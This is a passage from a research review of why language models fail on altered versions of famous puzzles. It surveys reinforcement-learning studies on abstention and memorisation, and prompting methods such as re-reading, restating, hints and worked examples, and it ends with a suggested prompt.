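The Sokoban result suggests that a model may get an altered puzzle wrong without treating the change as a misprint. The boat's limit in the river-crossing puzzle is nearly always 100 kg, so a model can learn to solve the puzzle without using the number. When the limit changes to 300 kg, the model may copy the new number into its solution but still plan for 100 kg, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

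### Changed logic puzzles

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. A program generated the puzzles, each with three to seven characters. Average accuracy rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight characters, more than the model saw in training, it rose from 1% to 67%.

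They then altered the training puzzles, using a test from *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024). In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. Zoey must be a knave and Oliver a knight. In the altered version, Zoey instead says that she or Oliver is a knight, so both must be knaves. A second kind of change only reorders the statements, which leaves the answer the same.

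The memorisation score combines accuracy on the training puzzles with the share of solved puzzles that the model fails after a change:

memorisation score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after the change)

Xie and colleagues scored models by multiplying the share of training puzzles a model solves by the share of those solved puzzles it fails after they are changed. A model that solves 90% of its training puzzles and still solves 80% of those after a change scores 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. During reinforcement learning, this score barely rose and sometimes fell, while accuracy on new puzzles improved. In a comparison model trained to imitate correct solutions, the score rose quickly and accuracy on new puzzles improved only slightly. They show these results only as curves.

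The comparison model was trained on poor examples. They were the shortest correct responses from the original model, which solved only 40% of three-person puzzles and hardly any of the large ones. A guess on a three-person puzzle has a one-in-eight chance of being right, so choosing the shortest correct response could favour guesses over careful solutions.

These puzzles also have no famous answer. A generator produced them, and each appeared in training alongside thousands of others with different statements, so training encouraged the model to read the statements. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning on varied puzzles doesn't have to produce memorised answers, but much weaker evidence about puzzles whose solutions the model learned in pretraining.

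The model also improved by 125% on AIME problems and 38% on AMC problems, relative to its starting scores. Those gains are poor evidence that the logic training carried over to mathematics, because Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models could complete many of the older competition problems from memory.

### Learning always to answer

The tendency to answer unanswerable questions may have a simpler cause than the tendency to repair text. If every training problem has an answer, an attempt that ends in "this can't be determined" never earns a reward for correctness, and it gets a negative advantage whenever another attempt in its group succeeds.

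In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition problems with PPO, a method that compares each reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The rate fell for all four models, on both mathematical and factual questions.

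This evidence is stronger than AbstentionBench's comparison of finished models because it compares the same model before and after a known course of training. However, the models' average rates of declining to answer started between zero and about 20%, so training removed an ability that was already weak. Only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the answer box counted, so a response that explained what was missing without using that phrase would have failed.

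Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same thing in a larger, more recent experiment. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, they scored how usefully models responded to problems with a missing premise. After reinforcement learning on answerable problems alone, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 22.8 to 8.7 and Qwen3-14B's from 29.2 to 5.3. Over the same training, the larger model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 43% to 69%, so ordinary benchmarks would have shown only the improvement.

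### Mixing unanswerable problems into training

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining to answer those. In one of their examples, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Without the words "starting with 1", the problem has many possible answers. A model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which fits the text but is not the only solution. The model trained on the mixed problems answered "I don't know".

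In the table, the first figure in each cell is for ordinary reinforcement learning and the second is for the mixture.

| Model | Declined, unanswerable word problems (%) | Declined, unanswerable factual questions (%) | Correct, GSM8K (%) | Correct, AMC 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
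| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

The mixture raised the three larger models' refusal rates far above their original levels. The smallest model learned to decline unanswerable problems only once they made up 30% of the mixture. It may have said "I don't know" so rarely that training had little to reinforce. Larger shares of unanswerable problems raised refusal rates further but also reduced accuracy more. When half the problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on the answerable benchmarks fell from about 55% to 45%.

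Shi and colleagues take the results on factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. Their tests can't show this, because all the answerable questions were mathematical. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything but a math problem would also score 99% on the unanswerable factual questions.

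The training data had faults too. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found about 13% of the rewrites unsatisfactory. Some of these may have been answerable, in which case training rewarded the model for declining to answer them.

Tong and colleagues wanted more from a model than refusal. If a problem says that James runs three sprints three times a week but omits the length of a sprint, the model could ask for the length, answer "nine times the length of a sprint", or just decline. Their rewards rank these responses:

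- asking for the missing fact: 1.0
- giving an answer in terms of the unknown: 0.6
- declining: 0.3
- stating an assumption and answering: −0.3
- making up the fact without saying so: −1.0

About 30% of the training problems lacked a premise. Qwen3-8B scored 51.7 after training with rewards that ranked the possible responses, compared with 48.7 after training that rewarded only "I don't know". For Qwen3-14B the scores were 57.2 and 49.4. Some of this advantage arises because the test used the same ranking as the rewards. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, training with the ranked rewards lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 2.4 and 4.2 points, and hardly lowered it on AIME 2024. Early in training the models learned to decline, and only later did they learn to ask for the missing information or answer conditionally.

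The penalty for stating an assumption is questionable when a problem may contain a misprint. A reply that states its assumption lets the user correct it, and is often more useful than a bare refusal.

Gu and colleagues trained two models with ordinary rewards, which roughly tripled the share of incomplete questions the models declined. In their other method, the model first judges whether a question is answerable. This method deducts a point for declining a complete question and gives zero for a wrong answer, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

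None of this shows that a model would read altered puzzles more carefully. Most altered puzzles have a plain answer, and a model that learns to treat odd problems as flawed could start declining to answer these puzzles too.

### Training on altered and abstracted problems

*AbstRaL* (2025) describes training closer to what altered puzzles require. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for turning a word problem into an abstract form that a symbolic tool can solve. For the approaching cars, the abstract form would be the distance divided by the sum of the speeds, whatever the numbers and the story. The method reduced the drop in accuracy caused by new numbers and distracting clauses in grade-school problems, and improved results on some tasks outside the training set.

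Abstraction removes details that shouldn't matter, so it suits variants that have new numbers or changes that don't affect the answer. For the puzzle in which the cars drive apart, it would help only if the model abstracted the text as written. If the model recognised the original puzzle and wrote down the usual formula, the abstract version would contain the same mistake, and the tool would return a wrong answer even though it made no error in solving the formula.

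*RIDE* (2025) reports that three small models improved after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems rewritten to be harder. This result is useful for mathematics, but it may not apply to altered puzzles, because a harder problem doesn't necessarily have a familiar answer that the model must reject.

The experiments by Lin and colleagues are the best guide to what training on altered puzzles might do. Varying a condition during training taught the model to read that condition, even with values it had never seen. This suggests training on many versions of each famous puzzle, including the original, and varying a detail that determines the answer. However, the Sokoban models learned to read new commands within only one game. Going from reading the boat's limit in a river crossing puzzle to recognizing that Monty Hall's host hasn't opened a door is a much bigger step.

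### General care or familiar tricks

Newer models may do better on altered puzzles because they follow the stated conditions more closely, or because they have learned the published alterations. Collections such as *Misguided Attention* and the benchmark by Williams and Huckle have been public since 2024, often with discussion of models' errors. A model could have learned them from web data even if its developer didn't intend it to. It would then have learned one answer for the original puzzle and another for the well-known alteration.

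A new alteration can separate these possibilities if its answer differs from those of both the original puzzle and the published variant. The answer to the locker puzzle is 10 in the original and 50 in the version by Malek and colleagues, which stops after the second person. If the puzzle instead stops after the first person, all 100 lockers are open. A model that answers 10 has fallen back on the original, one that answers 50 has probably learned the published trick, and one that answers 100 has used the condition it was given. Like scoring Sokoban by the old commands, this test shows which rule a wrong answer follows.

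Testing the original puzzles also matters, because a model that has learned to treat puzzles as altered may start giving the altered version's answer to the real Monty Hall problem, where the host does open a door. Testing only altered puzzles would not reveal this error.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results in the riddle study by Fascendini and colleagues are some evidence that the model is careful in general. It did well on both the original and the altered riddles, so it wasn't always assuming a trick or always assuming there was none. The researchers wrote the alterations for their own study, so the model is unlikely to have memorised those answers, though it could still have learned from similar riddles. Late 2026 models scored even higher on Google DeepMind's simple tasks, but those scores don't help show whether the models are careful in general, because there are no separate results for altered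 riddles.

The most direct evidence would come from training an open-weight model on altered versions of some famous puzzles and testing it on altered versions of others. If the model improved only on the puzzles in its training set, it would have learned just those tricks. If it also improved on altered puzzles of unrelated kinds and did no worse on the originals, the training would have taught it to read more carefully.

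## Re-reading, restating and other prompts

Users can change the prompt for an altered puzzle by repeating the question, asking the model to restate it in its own words, warning it against the familiar answer, or adding a solved example. Researchers have tested repeating and restating mainly on ordinary benchmarks, where the familiar method is usually the right one. Tests on altered problems have mostly used warnings and examples.

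### Why a second copy could help

A language model processes text from left to right, so the numbers it computes to represent each token can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones. This matters when the detail that alters a puzzle comes late. In the coin puzzle by Jang and colleagues, the rumour that one of 12 coins is heavier comes first, then the balance scale, then the statement that all the coins are identical, and finally the question of which one is heavier.

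If the prompt contains this text once, the model processes the rumour and the scale before it reaches the word "identical", so it represents those early words exactly as it would if the text had continued as the classic weighing puzzle. If the prompt contains the text twice, the second mention of the rumour comes after the first "identical", so the model can represent the rumour as false. This is the argument for re-reading, or giving the model the question twice.

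Even with one copy, though, the model can use the change when it processes the final question and writes the answer, because both come after "identical". A second copy only improves how the model represents the words before the change, and there are few of those if the change comes in the opening sentence. The second copy also repeats all the familiar wording, which might strengthen the association with the original puzzle.

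### Re-reading on ordinary benchmarks

In *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023) followed each question with the words "Read the question again:" and a second copy of the question. They ran 112 experiments on 14 datasets. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over seven arithmetic benchmarks.

| Model | Answering directly | Told to think step by step |
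|---|---|---|
| davinci-003 | +3.8 | +2.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | +0.8 | +2.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | +3.1 | +2.6 |

Re-reading usually helped a little. The main exception was ChatGPT when it answered directly. Its score on the algebra dataset AQuA fell from 63.8% to 59.5%. Xu and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT was trained on some of the test datasets, including worked solutions, and that the extra instruction disrupted what it had learned.

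On GSM8K, accuracy peaked when the model read the question two or three times, then declined. With too many copies, the model may start copying the question instead of answering it. Xu and colleagues also found that when Llama 2 processed words in the second copy, it attended to words in the first copy that come later in the question. So the model can use the proposed mechanism, but the attention pattern doesn't show that this caused the gains.

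The evidence from newer models is stronger. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the whole prompt for seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and asked them not to reason. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and fell significantly in none. Their significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results, split between rises and falls.

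Two of their checks support the left-to-right explanation. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help, so the extra length was not the cause. Repeating the prompt also helped more on multiple-choice questions when the answer options came before the question. In that order, a model given a single copy has to process the options before it sees the question. The most striking gain was on an artificial task, finding the 25th name in a list of 50 when the request came after the list. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21% to 97%.

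*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repeating questions made no difference on three question-answering datasets. According to Leviathan and colleagues, that study repeated only the question, not the whole prompt. If a passage comes before the question, the model still processes the passage without knowing the question. So if repetition helps by making up for left-to-right processing, repeating only the question should help little.

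Another possible explanation is that repetition gives the question a larger share of the model's attention. Han, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Question Tokens Deserve More Attention*, tested this without repeating the question. They multiplied Llama 3.1 8B's attention on the question by 1.5 and rescaled the rest to fit, and accuracy on AQuA rose by about five points.

If re-reading helps because of word order, it should help most on altered puzzles where the change comes late. If it helps by adding emphasis, the result is harder to predict, because a second copy emphasizes the familiar words as well as the changed one, and either could have the stronger effect. Comparing puzzles with early and late changes would help to separate the two explanations.

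There is less reason to expect repeating the prompt to help reasoning models. Leviathan and colleagues remark that models trained by reinforcement learning often repeat parts of the request unprompted, although they give no data on this. This repetition comes after the complete question, so it can have the same effect as a second copy in the prompt. When they told their models to think step by step, repeating the prompt helped in five of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in 22. But telling a model to think step by step differs from training it to reason, so these results are only a rough guide to how a model like DeepSeek-R1 would respond.

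When the user repeats the puzzle in the prompt, the copy always contains the changed detail, which the model may leave out if it restates the puzzle in its trace.

### Restating the question

In restating, the model writes its own version of the question before solving it. Rephrase and Respond, a well-known prompt from 2023, uses the instruction "Rephrase and expand the question, and respond." EchoPrompt, another early method, has the model only repeat the question before answering.

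Han and colleagues compared these with their own method, step-by-step reading. The basic version tells the model to read the question step by step. The full version also tells it to reconsider each sentence after reading the later ones, then refer back to these steps when answering. In the coin puzzle, the model would have to return to the rumour after reading that the coins are identical, which a second copy lets it do automatically. The table shows percentage accuracy on three sets of ordinary mathematics problems, with each answer decided by a majority of three attempts.

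| Prompt | GSM8K | ASDiv | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| no added instruction | 92.6 | 91.4 | 71.2 |
| think step by step | 94.9 | 93.8 | 73.9 |
| re-reading | 94.8 | 93.5 | 74.3 |
| EchoPrompt | 85.0 | 86.7 | 74.3 |
| Rephrase and Respond | 94.6 | 93.6 | 73.1 |
| step-by-step reading, basic | 95.4 | 94.2 | 75.1 |
| step-by-step reading, full | 96.7 | 94.6 | 76.3 |

The full version scored highest on all three sets, but it beat the instruction to think step by step by only one to two and a half points. Rephrase and Respond did no better than that instruction. EchoPrompt lowered accuracy on two of the sets, so even plain repetition can hurt when the model has to write it out.

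Han and colleagues also edited GSM8K problems so that later text corrected earlier text. In one, Carmen takes 15 minutes to finish a crossword "(Revise: 10 minutes)" and seven minutes to finish a sudoku "(Revise: 5 minutes)", and she solves four crosswords "(Revise: 3 crossword puzzles)" and eight sudokus. With the corrections, she spends 3 × 10 + 8 × 5 = 70 minutes instead of 116. Accuracy fell as the number of corrections rose. These problems resemble altered puzzles more than most benchmark problems do, because the model has to discard a value it has already processed. Unlike the changes in an altered puzzle, though, each correction is labelled.

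Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Task, Different Statement*, studied restating more strictly. They separated the rewriting from the solving and accepted only what they call legal rewrites. A legal rewrite keeps every fact, quantity and assumption, keeps the constraints and the goal, allows the same correct answers in the same format, and gives away no part of the solution. They used three families of rewrites:

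- Decomposition lists the smaller goals on the way to the answer. For the boat that drifts downstream for eight hours, these would be how far it drifted, how fast it can return, and how long that takes.
- Typed reformulation presents the task as a different kind of reasoning, such as planning or checking.
- Concept reduction strips out the story and leaves the quantities and relations, in the extreme case as symbols.

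Eight models averaged 56.0% on 1,064 problems in mathematics, logic and programming. The average rose to 83.6% when Zhang and colleagues marked all the answers and then chose the best version of each problem. Users can't do this because they would need to know the right answer. More attempts also raise the chance that one succeeds, so Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect by running GPT-4o mini repeatedly on the original wording. It solved 43.7% of the problems in one attempt and 54.8% in at least one of six. It solved 60.3% at least once with the original and five free paraphrases, and 76.0% with the original and a fixed set of permitted rewrites. The kind of rewrite therefore mattered as well as the number of attempts. The free paraphrases alone produced worse results than the original wording.

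The choice of rewrite family mattered too. On classification problems, decomposition raised accuracy by 16.7 points, while typed reformulation lowered it by 23.6. A selection rule based on these patterns rewrote 199 of another 1,064 problems and raised accuracy on those 199 by an average of 11.0 points, or about two points over the whole set. Llama 3.1 8B gained 31 points on the rewritten problems, but GPT-5-mini, the clearest case of a reasoning model in the group, gained only two points, or about four problems.

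When GPT-4o instead chose the rewrites without the learned patterns, accuracy on the rewritten problems fell by an average of 5.6 points. But the figures for this comparison are inconsistent. Llama 3.1 8B lost 6.7 points over the whole set but only one point on the fifth of the problems that GPT-4o rewrote, even though its score on the unchanged problems should have stayed the same. The evidence that the rule works is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much rewriting without it lowers accuracy.

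### When a restatement brings back the original

A careless paraphrase that replaces an unusual condition with the usual one turns an altered puzzle back into the original. Careless paraphrasing may still lead to the right answer on an ordinary problem, because the usual condition is normally the correct one.

This seems to have happened with the drifting boat. Yan and colleagues reproduce the text that OpenAI's website displayed of o1's thinking. The text gives the boat's speed in still water, the speed of the current and the eight hours, but omits that the boat was drifting. o1 then added the two speeds, as if the boat had been sailing, and got the familiar answer of 12 hours. The displayed text may be only a summary of the reasoning, so it doesn't prove that the omission caused the error. But anyone working from that restatement alone would make the same mistake.

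A model can also state the substitution openly when it restates the puzzle. In the ant puzzle by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, one model wrote that it was interpreting "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction", then solved the original puzzle. A user who reads this can at least see where the model departed from the text.

Concept reduction carries a similar risk. The word "drifting" could be mistaken for a story detail, and a rewrite that kept only the numbers would lose it. Zhang and colleagues' legality rules forbid this, and their checks included a program that looked for missing numbers, a review by GPT-4o, and human audits. The program wouldn't catch a missing "drifting", and a model that reviews a rewrite may share the solver's bias towards the original. When Yan and colleagues used GPT-4o to mark answers to altered puzzles, it would dispute the puzzle even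 when given the correct answer, unless instructed not to.

Naming the source of a problem may be even riskier. Yan and colleagues' benchmark also has 57 pairs of questions about images, many of them famous optical illusions. One picture shows identical shaded diamonds that together seem to get darker from top to bottom. The altered question asks whether each diamond gets darker from top to bottom. The answer is no, because each one gets darker from bottom to top.

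| Model | Original image questions (%) | Altered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 91.2 | 17.9 |
| o1 | 90.2 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 87.0 | 14.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.2 | 38.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off | 57.5 | 33.7 |

Yan and colleagues found in the responses that these OpenAI models were much more likely to summarise where an image came from, while the Claude models usually didn't. They call such summaries a double-edged sword, because recognising the illusion helps a model answer the original question but can keep it from noticing a change. The model families differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the summary. Asking one model to identify the illusion in half of the trials and telling it not to in the other half would isolate that effect.

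Moving a puzzle to a new setting has the opposite effect, because it removes the cues that lead a model to recall the original. Models did better on Malek and colleagues' context-shifted versions than on the trivialised puzzles, but screening those rewrites required knowing the right answer in advance, which a user doesn't. If a user asks a model to turn the chameleons into football fans, and the model has already misread the numbers, the new version will contain the same mistake. To catch it, the user would have to compare the two versions condition by condition.

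### Hints against the familiar answer

Jang and colleagues tested three hints on their altered mathematics problems, using Qwen3-32B in thinking mode. The hints correspond to the three patterns they found in failed traces: reinterpreting a condition, suspecting an error in the text, and following only some of the instructions. The added text stated that the problem had no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions as given. The table shows pass@1 in per cent.

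| Prompt | Altered AIME | Original AIME | Altered MATH-500 | Original MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no hint | 29.6 | 72.8 | 30.6 | 85.5 |
| hint 1 | 42.7 | 75.7 | 40.5 | 85.5 |
| hint 2 | 37.5 | 73.5 | 37.0 | 85.0 |
| hint 3 | 36.0 | 69.9 | 32.0 | 87.0 |

Hint 1 raised accuracy by 13 points on the altered AIME problems and 10 points on the altered MATH problems, without lowering it on the originals. A strict token limit raised accuracy more on the altered problems but made the model perform far worse on the originals, so the hint is far more practical. With only 34 altered AIME problems and four attempts at each, chance may account for part of the AIME gain, but the similar result on the MATH problems makes that gain more credible.

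Jang and colleagues focus more on the failures that remained, and write that the model kept relying on familiar reasoning. Their perception scores support this. On the altered AIME problems, hint 1 raised the share of attempts that passed the perception check from 77% to 86%, but the share of all attempts that passed the check and still ended in a wrong answer fell only from about 51% to 47%. The hint therefore seems to have helped Qwen recognize the conditions more than it helped Qwen follow them.

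Hint 1 also raised Qwen's performance no higher than it was without thinking mode. The experiment didn't include the trivialised puzzles, where thinking mode had hurt performance most and the answer keys are more reliable. A user may not be able to reproduce the set-up exactly, because Jang and colleagues describe adding the hint to the model's response, not to the question.

In their introduction, Jang and colleagues also announce an algorithm that automatically restates a problem to prevent this kind of failure. The paper's experiments cover token limits and hints but not the algorithm, and the results on the project page don't include it either. Their work therefore provides no evidence that restating helps with altered problems.

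### Worked examples

An example can show the model what kind of care a problem needs. Yan and colleagues tried two kinds with their altered text puzzles: the original version of the same puzzle with its solution, for comparison, and one or five different altered puzzles with their solutions. The "statement" in the table is their assurance that the text is correct and should be read literally. Scores are percentages.

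| Model | Long reasoning | No help | Original | Original and statement | One altered puzzle | Five altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | yes | 29.9 | 38.2 | 49.4 | 34.4 | 43.9 |
| o3-mini | yes | 24.9 | 35.7 | 38.1 | 34.3 | 37.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 22.7 | 28.4 | 29.0 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | no | 26.6 | 32.7 | 41.3 | 31.0 | 38.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | off | 26.8 | 29.5 | 38.5 | 30.8 | 38.1 |
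| Gemini 2.0 Pro | no | 20.9 | 24.6 | 34.9 | 26.2 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4o | no | 21.3 | 23.8 | 31.4 | 18.7 | 31.3 |

Across these models and two others, including the original puzzle alone raised scores by an average of five points, and including it with the statement raised them by 12.5. One altered example raised scores by about four points, and five examples raised them by ten. The best score was still below 50%, although most of these models usually solve the original puzzles.

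The three reasoning models gained an average of about eight points from seeing the original, compared with fewer than four for the other models. The reasoning models may have used their traces to compare the two versions. But R1 gained almost nothing from any further help.

In one example, o1 missed the change even though it was given the original puzzle and its solution. In the original, four people must cross a river with one swimming ring, which holds two at a time. Alone they would take 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes, and a pair moves at the slower person's speed. Someone has to keep bringing the ring back, and the crossing takes 17 minutes. In the altered version, only people who can't swim need the ring, and the first three can swim. The fourth person can share it with the third while the other two swim, so everyone is across in ten minutes. In o1's answer, someone still carried the ring back.

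o1 missed the quicker solution, but its familiar answer isn't strictly wrong. The altered puzzle still requires everyone to cross within 17 minutes, and the old schedule does that under the new rules too.

Examples also have practical drawbacks. Someone who can supply the original puzzle and point out the difference has little need for the model to find it. Five altered examples may lead a model to treat an ordinary question as a trick, which the published comparison didn't test because it covers only altered puzzles. Huang and colleagues concluded from their hard mathematics variants that showing a model the original problem can also mislead it.

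### Prohibitions

The prompt by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues forbids the model from using outside knowledge or memorised solutions, assuming anything the puzzle leaves unstated, or adopting "standard" interpretations that the text doesn't give. If information is missing, the model should reply that it can't solve the puzzle and name what is missing. They tested the prompt on their 149 altered puzzles with five open models, none of which had long reasoning.

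| Model | Ordinary prompt (%) | With prohibitions (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM | 26.8 | 36.9 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7 | 56.4 | 6.7 |
| Phi 4 | 32.2 | 38.3 | 6.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 | 27.5 | 5.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9 | 35.6 | 4.7 |

Every model improved, although the smallest gain was only seven puzzles. The paper's appendix mentions an improvement of about 10% for commercial models but doesn't give a score for each one. That figure is the only evidence here that might apply to reasoning models, and it is too vague to rely on.

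The prohibitions may not account for all of the gains, because the prompt also includes instructions to read the problem twice, list the given information, work step by step, and check the answer against the question. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues state that the prohibitions and the steps worked better together than either did alone, but they give no figures for the separate parts. They also refined the wording after studying failures on benchmark problems. If those problems included the test puzzles, the gains would be smaller on new puzzles.

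Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing re-reading on altered puzzles, but it mixes re-reading with half a dozen other instructions. The studies devoted to re-reading used ordinary benchmarks. A direct test would give a reasoning model each original and altered puzzle in two prompts that differ only in whether the puzzle appears once or twice. If the second copy helped only on the altered puzzles, it would be helping the model notice the change. If it helped equally on both kinds, it would be improving comprehension generally.

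### A prompt to try

The following prompt combines the more promising parts. The combination itself is untested.

> The problem below is worded exactly as I intend. It may resemble a well-known problem but differ from it in a way that changes the answer. First copy out each condition and the question word for word. Do not replace a condition with a more usual one. Then solve the problem from those conditions alone, and check your answer against each of them. If the problem has no answer or a necessary fact is missing, tell me.
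>
> [The problem, pasted in twice if the model is not using long reasoning.]

The evidence for its parts varies in strength:

- **The wording is intended.** This has the best support on altered problems. Similar statements helped most of the models that Yan and colleagues tested, and Jang and colleagues' hints helped Qwen3-32B. The statement also lowered most models' accuracy on the original puzzles, usually by less than five points but by far more in Gemini 2.0 Pro.
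- **It may differ from a well-known problem.** The support is indirect. Five altered examples raised scores by about ten points, perhaps because they put the models on their guard, and one sentence is a much cheaper warning.
- **Copy the conditions word for word.** Step-by-step reading helped slightly on ordinary mathematics, but EchoPrompt did harm there. The reason to ask for a copy and not a paraphrase is the drifting boat, since a user can quickly compare a copy with the question and see whether a word has gone missing.
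- **Do not replace a condition, and check the answer.** Both instructions resemble parts of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' prompt, which helped five small models. Their separate effects are unknown.
- **Say if there is no answer.** Bamgbose and colleagues found that a similar instruction made models much better at handling flawed questions, although it also caused some needless objections.
- **Paste the problem in twice.** This has strong support on ordinary benchmarks for models that answer without reasoning, and none yet on altered puzzles.

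How much these prompts can help depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, already solved most of the altered riddles by Fascendini and colleagues without them.

A user who knows which detail is unusual can also state it in two ways. o1's answer to the boat problem didn't account for the change when the text described the boat only as "floating" or only as "drifting", but did when the text used both words. This is a single case, but adding a word takes little effort. A user who isn't sure the text is correct would do better to leave out the first sentence of the prompt and ask the model to answer the problem as written, then mention any condition that looks like a misprint.
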